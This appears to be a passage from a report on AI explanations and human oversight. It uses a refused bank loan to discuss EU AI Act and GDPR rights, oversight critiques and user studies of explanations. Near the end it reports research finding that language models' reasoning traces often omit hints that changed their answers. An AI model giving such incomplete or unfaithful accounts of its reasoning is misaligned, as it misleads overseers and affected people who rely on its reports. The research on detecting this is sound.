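| Appeal and redress | Part of accountability | Mainly a task for the organisation, under "measure" and "manage" |

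NIST uses "interpretable" to refer to what an output means, not how the model works, much as Broniatowski did in his earlier report for the institute. A supplier could therefore satisfy NIST's description with a model that Rudin would call a black box. The EU checklist is closer to Rudin's view, because one of its questions is whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

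For models that nobody can explain, the expert group called for other measures, such as traceable decisions, audits and clear information about what the system can do. It also said that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. On this view, a bank that cannot explain its model has to do more of the checking itself. But neither document is binding, and a bank could assess itself against either list, conclude that its performance is satisfactory and publish the result.

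### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act turns parts of these lists into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

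Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, a provider's instructions to a deployer must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For example, the instructions for a loan model would warn the bank if the model often errs when debt records are over three months old. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, but the article does not require a readable model or any particular method of explanation. The instructions go to the bank, so the loan applicant receives nothing directly under the article.

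Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
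- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These abilities follow the steps of noticing, judging and acting. Whether an override takes effect depends on the bank, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer who can only pass on the model's decision would not qualify.

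The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. She has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and no other EU law provides the same right.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit models, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design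 later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the Omnibus, gives it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to credit models until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then might not succeed.

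### What counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the loan. Article 15 entitles people to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

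The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

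An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that the agency should give the woman it had scored the data and formula it had used, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that the person can understand and use to contest the decision. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the ground that its system is too complicated.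 For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

The ruling conflicts with two earlier readings of the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation creates no binding right to an explanation, but the CJEU found one. Rudin doubted that an explanation would have to be accurate, but the CJEU requires it to describe the principles actually applied, which an inaccurate explanation cannot do. She was right that it need not be complete, since the CJEU does not require companies to disclose the whole algorithm.

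This affects the choice of explanation method, although the CJEU did not discuss any by name. If a bank explains its model with a simpler approximation, the reasons it gives may not be the factors that determined the model's output. Shapley values would not be enough by themselves, because they measure each input's share of a prediction, which is generally not the effect of changing that input. A counterfactual that the bank has checked on the real model fits the CJEU's example much better. A points score that the bank actually uses would also fit, provided the bank explained it in plain language.

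The applicant still cannot verify most of this herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. She may therefore have to trust their check, although the CJEU also held that Austria could not apply a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The process can also take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the woman more information, and the CJEU gave its ruling in February 2025.

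### The refused loan under these rules

If the bank were in the EU, the applicant could combine several rights:

| What she needs | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To see the $1,000 debt on her file | GDPR, Article 15 | Available |
| To have the bank correct it | GDPR, Article 16 | Available |
| An explanation of an automated refusal | GDPR, Article 15 | Available |
| A person to reconsider an automated refusal | GDPR, Article 22 | Available if the bank relies on the contract or her consent |
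| An explanation of the AI's role in a refusal by a person | AI Act, Article 86 | Start date unclear |
| An overseer who can override the model | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027, with exemptions for older systems |

Her most useful rights may be to see and correct her data, because the error is in her file. But correcting the file does not reverse the refusal, so she also has to contest the decision or apply again.

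Her right to an explanation may depend on what the loan officer did. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign the letter. The decision would probably also count as automated if the officer passed on the result of the bank's own model and had no power to change it. But if an officer with real authority reviewed her file and agreed with the model, Article 22 might not apply.

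In that situation Article 86 could help, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited, since it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. For loans, though, it fills a large gap. Until it clearly applies, an applicant could have a weaker right to an explanation because a person took part in the decision, even if that person made the same mistake as the model.

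### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, rejects the assumption behind rules such as Article 14 that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed about 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies rely on this assumption, although the evidence suggests it is wrong. In Anthropic's later experiment, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, which fits his argument.

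Green argues that such rules also do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. When the algorithm injures someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. Rules meant to protect people then make it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise be hard to justify. The bank could point to its officers in the same way. It could give them an override button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and they might still accept almost every refusal. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrongful refusals they must catch.

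The AI Act does not rely on human overseers alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists its other requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant to deal in particular with the risks that remain after these are met, so a bank that has barely tested its model could not excuse itself by pointing to its loan officers. But the risks that testing and design failed to remove may be the hardest for a person to notice.

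Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. A bank could meet the evidence requirement by running a trial that includes loan refusals known to be wrong and counting how many of those its officers reverse. The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, though a financial regulator could review the trial before the bank used the model.

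His objection is weaker against the review that follows a complaint. An officer who receives the applicant's proof of payment knows what to check, and doesn't have to notice the paid-off debt unprompted while looking for mistakes in 80 routine files a day. Human intervention under the GDPR could therefore work even where routine monitoring fails, as long as the officer has the authority to change the result.

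### Whether "trustworthy" systems deserve trust

Critics also object to the word "trustworthy". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU expert group, argued in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy. He said industry had invented trustworthy AI as a marketing idea, and accused companies of using debates about ethics to delay binding rules.

One answer is to use the word "trustworthy" only for properties that someone can test, such as accuracy on recent loans or the difference in error rates between groups of borrowers. This resembles what Afroogh and colleagues call reliance, which rests on performance that people can check. It also addresses Metzinger's point about machines, because nobody has to trust the machine as if it were a person. A bank could still choose tests that make its system look good, so someone independent has to choose the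 tests or at least repeat them.

The Omnibus partly does this by allowing the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to inspect companies' premises, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. These powers cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which probably do not include a bank's own credit model. In the loan example, the data protection authority can already demand the personal data and other information it needs for an investigation.

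An auditor who works for another company is not necessarily independent. If the bank selects the auditor, pays the fee and decides which records to provide, the auditor has reason to be lenient and may never see the worst cases. A regulator that chooses the auditor and gives them full access avoids both problems. The findings also need consequences, such as an order to fix the model or stop using it.

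### Records from the system, requests from the user

An organisation can meet most of its duties with an opaque model. It must test the model's performance on the people it will be used to assess, test it again when the data or the model changes, and document where it is likely to fail. For each decision, the organisation should log the model version, the input data, the output and what the officer did with the result. Without those records, the bank could not reconstruct why it refused this applicant six months ago, and an auditor could not tell whether officers ever overrode the model.

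To use her rights, the applicant must learn that the bank used an automated system, ask for her data and the explanation, understand the answer, and contest the refusal, all in whatever time she can spare. People with little time or confidence are the most likely to give up. BEUC wants guidelines that link an explanation under Article 86 to a complaint to the authorities if the explanation suggests that the company broke the law. It warns that the right to an explanation could otherwise become a formality.

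BEUC also proposes that companies send explanations without being asked, and that they promptly give reasons if they refuse one. This would remove the applicant's first obstacle. She would still have to spot the $1,000 debt in the explanation or on her file, and send the bank proof that she had paid it.

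## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

The applicant knows that the debt has been paid, but the loan officer has only the file, the model's output and any explanation that comes with it. Explanations are supposed to help people in the officer's position notice when an output is wrong. Researchers have tested this with feature attributions, highlighted words or image regions, similar past cases, and models simple enough to show in full. They have run far fewer of these tests than one would expect from the number of papers on explainable AI.

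### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of scientific papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The team read those 253 and found that in 128 of them, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, researchers had tested their explanations on people.

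The real share is probably higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a count ten times as high would bring the share to only 7%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of their 617 conference papers tested explanations on people. They used a language model to answer questions about each paper instead of searching for set phrases, and they kept only papers that were mainly about explainability. Suh and colleagues' total includes any paper that mentions explainability in its abstract, even if it only applies an existing method to new data. Among the conference papers, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, about five times the share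 that tested them on people.

*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analyses 607 papers that include user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues counted. Because it covers only such papers, it does not give the share of all papers that include user studies. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, or lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, and few resembled real use. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the output. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the content of an explanation or just looked at the case for longer because something was highlighted.

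Suh and colleagues saw similar problems in the 128 papers they accepted. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether an explanation seemed explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously bad one, and such questions tend to favour explanations. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

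### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

The best-known test of readable models is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a series of online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's predictions and the weight it gave to each input, while others saw only the predictions.

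Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its price estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. The experiments included a few odd apartments, such as a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, that the model priced much too high. Participants who could see the weights were worse at correcting these large mistakes than those who could not.

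The participants in the apartment experiments were online workers judging one apartment at a time. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem when people with medical knowledge read a whole model before anyone used it. The apartment experiments are evidence against relying on users to find faults in a readable model while they make individual decisions, but they don't show that experts who read the model beforehand would miss the same faults.

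*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addressed a flaw in many earlier experiments, which had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people accept that AI's answers would improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI's help made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

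*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) later reanalysed the review tasks. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when both of the rates that make it up change. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise the agreement rate from 90% to 95% but lower the error recovery rate from 50% to 30%. Users gain 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points from accepting more correct answers and lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 from accepting more wrong ones, so their accuracy stays the same although they catch fewer errors. The comparison group also saw how confident the AI was in each answer, so people in it may already have known where to be careful.

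Professionals can be misled too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, in an experiment also described in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw a normal model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. One bias, for example, was to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The experiment also varied whether clinicians saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

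| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with highlighted X-ray | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with highlighted X-ray | −9.1 points |

The highlights recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this difference could be due to chance. A clinician could have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. But about two-thirds of participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased in this way, so they may not have been looking for it. The experiment used written cases instead of real patients and tested only one kind of explanation.

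In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. About half the comparisons involved explanations, but the explanations made no significant difference. The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and averages over many tasks and types of explanation, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm.

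### Better results in 2025 and 2026

Choosing better examples can help people notice errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 people recruited online checked an AI's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each digit came with three training examples from the class the AI had predicted. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them labelled wrongly, and rated how much they agreed with each label.

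The usual method picks the examples closest to the digit in question, which can make the AI's errors seem reasonable. If the AI misclassifies a badly written 5 as a 4, the closest 4s in the training data may be badly written ones that look like a 5. Ford and Keane's method instead picks typical examples, so that a misclassified digit looks out of place beside them. It builds an average image of each class, identifies the regions that matter most for recognising that class, and chooses examples close to the average in those regions.

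| | Usual examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the AI's labels | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Wrong judgements | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Agreement with wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Agreement with correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The new examples made people doubt wrong labels more and barely changed their agreement with correct ones, as a useful explanation should. Trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ reliably between the groups, so a survey of trust and satisfaction would not have detected the improvement.

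The study compares two kinds of example but has no group without examples, so it cannot show that either kind is better than none. Half the labels were wrong. A system in use would probably make errors less often, and people are likely to be less watchful when errors are rare. Participants only had to say whether a label was right, not supply the correct one. A loan officer would find this method harder to use, because people can see at a glance that a digit looks out of place, but an unusual borrower may still repay.

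*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) also reported good results from a medical trial. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with an AI's predictions alone, or with predictions and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. When the advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who was right 80% of the time without AI would then be right about 88% of the time.

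That figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of being given the right answer. It does not show how much the annotations contributed, or whether they helped clinicians reject the 20% of advice that was wrong. Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, which is likely when an AI is usually right. Annotations could therefore improve overall accuracy by persuading people to accept correct advice, without helping anyone catch an error.

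### Why people miss errors despite an explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants who saw the weights had too many numbers to take in and paid less attention to the apartment itself. They tested this by pointing out unusual features to participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared. A bank could likewise flag unusual files, such as one that lists a debt with no recent activity, to direct the officer's attention to the applicant's records instead of the model's arithmetic.

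People also misread explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two kinds of bar chart for explaining predictions about wine quality, forest types and people's incomes. Signed attributions show how strongly each input counted and in which direction. Unsigned importance scores leave out the direction and show only the inputs that supported the prediction. Twenty students thought aloud while using the charts to guess the AI's output. With signed attributions, all of them added up the bars on each side. With unsigned scores, they used several strategies, and one student treated the scores as data about the wine, deciding that the wine must be "type 1" whenever acidity had a longer bar than alcohol.

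The team then turned these strategies into computer models and compared them with the answers of 335 online participants. Among those using unsigned scores, between 22% and 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. Another 3% to 7% fitted a strategy that mistook the scores for data. People with signed attributions did significantly better than people with no explanation, and marginally better than people with unsigned scores. These conditions were fairly favourable, since there were only five inputs. The researchers had also excluded 165 people, about a third of the total, for failing a check on whether they understood the charts, which a bank could not do with its loan officers.

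Even the successful strategy has limited use for catching errors, because participants were predicting the AI's output, not judging whether it was correct. SHAP's attributions add up to the output even when the output is wrong.

Checking an explanation may also take more effort than it saves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Drawing the AI's route reduced overreliance in difficult mazes, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. The route made less difference in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the route. Explanations that were harder to follow were less useful, and higher pay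 for correct answers made people more careful.

The same reasoning applies to the bank. If an officer believes that the model is wrong in one case out of 20, and checking an explanation takes two minutes, the officer can expect to spend 40 minutes to find one error, and longer if the check misses some errors. With 80 applications a day and little reward for finding mistakes, the officer can reasonably accept the model's output without checking the explanation, even if that is bad for the applicant.

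*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) takes a stricter view, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because people can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Most explanations do not, because knowing which inputs a model used rarely proves that its conclusion is right. By this standard, "debt raised the risk by 0.35" is of little use, but the officer can check "the file lists a $1,000 debt to this lender" with a phone call.

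Some people would rather not see an explanation. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment in which people acted as loan officers and could choose whether to see explanations of an AI's risk scores. When they stood to gain from following the scores, they tended to avoid explanations that might reveal the influence of race or gender. Clearer explanations would not help here. A bank would have to change how it pays its officers, or have someone with no stake in the loans check for discrimination.

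### What an ideal user could gain

All these reasons concern the user. An explanation can also fail because it contains nothing the user needs. Guo and colleagues propose a way to measure this using decision theory, which studies how someone should act when they are uncertain. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information and always takes the best action. The ideal user's average score with information *V* is:

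R(*V*) = average over *v* of [ max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*) ]

Here *v* is the information in a particular case, *a* is an action (such as approving a loan), *s* is the truth (such as whether the borrower will repay), and *u* is the score for taking action *a* when the truth is *s*. E(… | *v*) is the expected score given the information. Nobody with the same information can score higher on average, so R(*V*) is an upper limit for real users.

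The first result is that the ideal user gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so it cannot add information about the truth to what those already contain. With *X* for the case, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation:

R(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An ideal user who has all the model's inputs needs neither its prediction nor an explanation of it. Expecting explanations to help therefore means assuming that real people miss some of the information in a case. That is a safe assumption about a loan officer with a few minutes per file, but the possible benefit depends on how much the officer misses.

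Suppose that 70% of a bank's applicants would repay, and that the score is simply the share of correct decisions:

| What the ideal user sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 70% |
| Only the officers' decisions, made without explanations | 80% |
| The officers' decisions and the explanations | 81% |
| The whole file | 85% |

The whole file is worth 15 percentage points. The officers' decisions already capture ten of these, so an explanation can add five at most. The information in the explanation accounts for only one of those five. Officers can gain the other four only if the explanation prompts them to use the file better. The last step is to give explanations to randomly chosen officers and measure how much their decisions improve.

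Guo and colleagues applied this method to the review tasks from Bansal and colleagues' study. Most of the explanations added almost no information to the decisions people had made without them. Bansal's team could have predicted their disappointing result by running these calculations after a small trial without explanations.

The method led to a different conclusion about an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants did this poorly on their own, capturing only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. But highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the improvement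 may have had little to do with the model's reasons, which is why placebo explanations are needed.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld. They argue that an explanation that proves nothing by itself can still help if it leads people to use what they already know, for example by showing them that the model is unreliable for this type of case. This seems logically right, and it allows for more kinds of useful explanation than Fok and Weld do. Verification is still the more practical goal for a designer, because it is easier to predict whether an officer can check a claim than whether a hint will remind the officer of something useful.

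The proof that explanations are redundant assumes that the available information is fixed. But an explanation that mentions the $1,000 debt might lead the officer to phone the applicant and obtain proof of payment that was not in the file, so neither the model nor an ideal reader of the file could have known about it. Prompting someone to look for new information may be the most valuable thing an explanation can do for the applicant, and an experiment that gives participants a fixed set of facts will not detect this benefit.

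The method also needs data on what the right decision was, which a bank has only for the loans it made. For images and text, Guo and colleagues have to group similar cases before estimating anything, and the results depend partly on how they group them.

### Making people decide first

If people accept AI answers without thinking, a designer can make them think before they see one, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants either made their own decision before seeing the AI's, waited before its answer appeared, or had to click to see it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates but keep a similar taste. All three versions used a simulated AI with explanations.

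As a group, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and explanation straight away. People least liked the designs that helped them most. The benefit was larger for people who generally enjoy demanding mental work, who may have needed the help less.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with help from an AI that malfunctioned more and more. The physicians' performance declined along with the AI's reliability, even at stages where they were more accurate than the AI. The decline also occurred among physicians who had to make their own classification first.

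Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. At the start, the physicians were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong, so their accuracy of about 58% was also their error recovery rate.

In that last stage, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, that the task involved a single skill, and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly. But a total failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, which makes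 the physicians' difficulty more worrying.

The two experiments differ in ways that might explain their results. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with showing an explained answer immediately, and their AI did not get worse over time. Schlicker and colleagues studied whether people notice that a system they have been using has stopped working. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the AI's, but they still have to choose between the two. A physician who is unsure about a faint murmur may guess, see a different answer from the AI and accept it.

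In the trial, physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some may have blamed themselves or the recordings for the growing disagreement. According to Neely, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

In another trial, which Bihorac describes, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI, and either the physician or the AI gave an opinion first. The physicians' reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The order did affect how much the AI agreed with them. Its answer contained all three of a physician's proposed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. This exploratory analysis covered 58 exchanges, but it suggests that the AI's second opinion may partly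 repeat the physician's unless the physician's answer is hidden from it. Bihorac recommends that hospitals ask suppliers for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an opinion before either sees the other's.

A bank could arrange this easily, because its risk model does not need the officer's opinion as an input. The officer would record a provisional decision before seeing the model's. To limit the extra work, the bank could require this only for a random sample of files and for refusals close to the threshold. The recorded disagreements could also help analysts find errors. Neely reports that Schlicker and colleagues suggest organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. If officers and the model began to disagree more often about applicants with old debts, an analyst could notice within days that the debt records had gone wrong, even if every officer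 had eventually deferred to the model.

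## What explanations written by language models do to users' judgement

Charts of feature attributions take practice to read. A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, such as "The applicant still owes another lender $1,000, which makes a default more likely." A loan officer understands that at once. But the sentence is false if the applicant has paid the debt, and it may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

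### What the user sees

Many language models write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace improves the model's answers and looks like a record of how the model reached them. Users of the best-known commercial models rarely see it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary of the trace.

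A model can also write a justification after it has answered, either because the user asks for one or because the product always adds one. Sometimes a second model writes it. This justification cannot have influenced the answer, unlike the trace, which the model can draw on when it produces the answer.

A bank could also use a language model to put another program's explanation into words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Martens and colleagues turned SHAP values into short stories. In 93% of cases, general users found the stories more convincing than the values alone. The stories also greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

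### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Researchers can test a trace by adding something to a question that should not affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models, including one of Anthropic's own, by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace often did not mention it. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result does not show how often current traces leave out what influenced the answer. A bank could run a similar test by changing only the postcode on a loan file. If the recommendation changed and the trace did not mention the postcode, the bank would know the trace was incomplete.

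Palod and colleagues go further and question whether a trace has to make sense to a reader. They cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces with no clear meaning, and in which a trace's correctness was only loosely related to the answer's. Much of this evidence comes from their own research group. They also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones.

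Asking the model a follow-up question may not help either. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a clinic that uses a points score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing and a raised level of the protein troponin each add one point, being over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts one point. A patient needs two points to qualify. One patient has 1.5 points until her troponin result comes back high, which takes her to 2.5, and staff can see exactly what changed the decision.

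The clinic then adds a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The reply sounds reasonable but does not specify what result the chatbot would give. The doctor would learn more by changing the troponin value and running the chatbot again, several times if its answers vary.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to do with it. An officer checking a recommendation can use any reason they can check with a phone call, even if that reason played no part in the recommendation. An applicant contesting a refusal needs the real reasons, and so does an auditor. The CJEU requires explanations of automated decisions to describe the principles actually applied, so a bank would probably be taking a legal risk if it sent applicants a model's own explanation without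 testing it.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their choice after each of these last two steps. The explanation was either a few lines written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a different model.

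| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate, while the explanation increased only their confidence. When the AI disagreed with them, participants who were initially least confident adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. This reluctance to switch protects people whose confidence is justified, but it also keeps overconfident people from accepting a correction.

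Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. One used ten hard visual puzzles and the other ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten in every group. Instead of an explanation, some participants saw the probability the AI gave each option.

| Task and support | Agreement rate | Error recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
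| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

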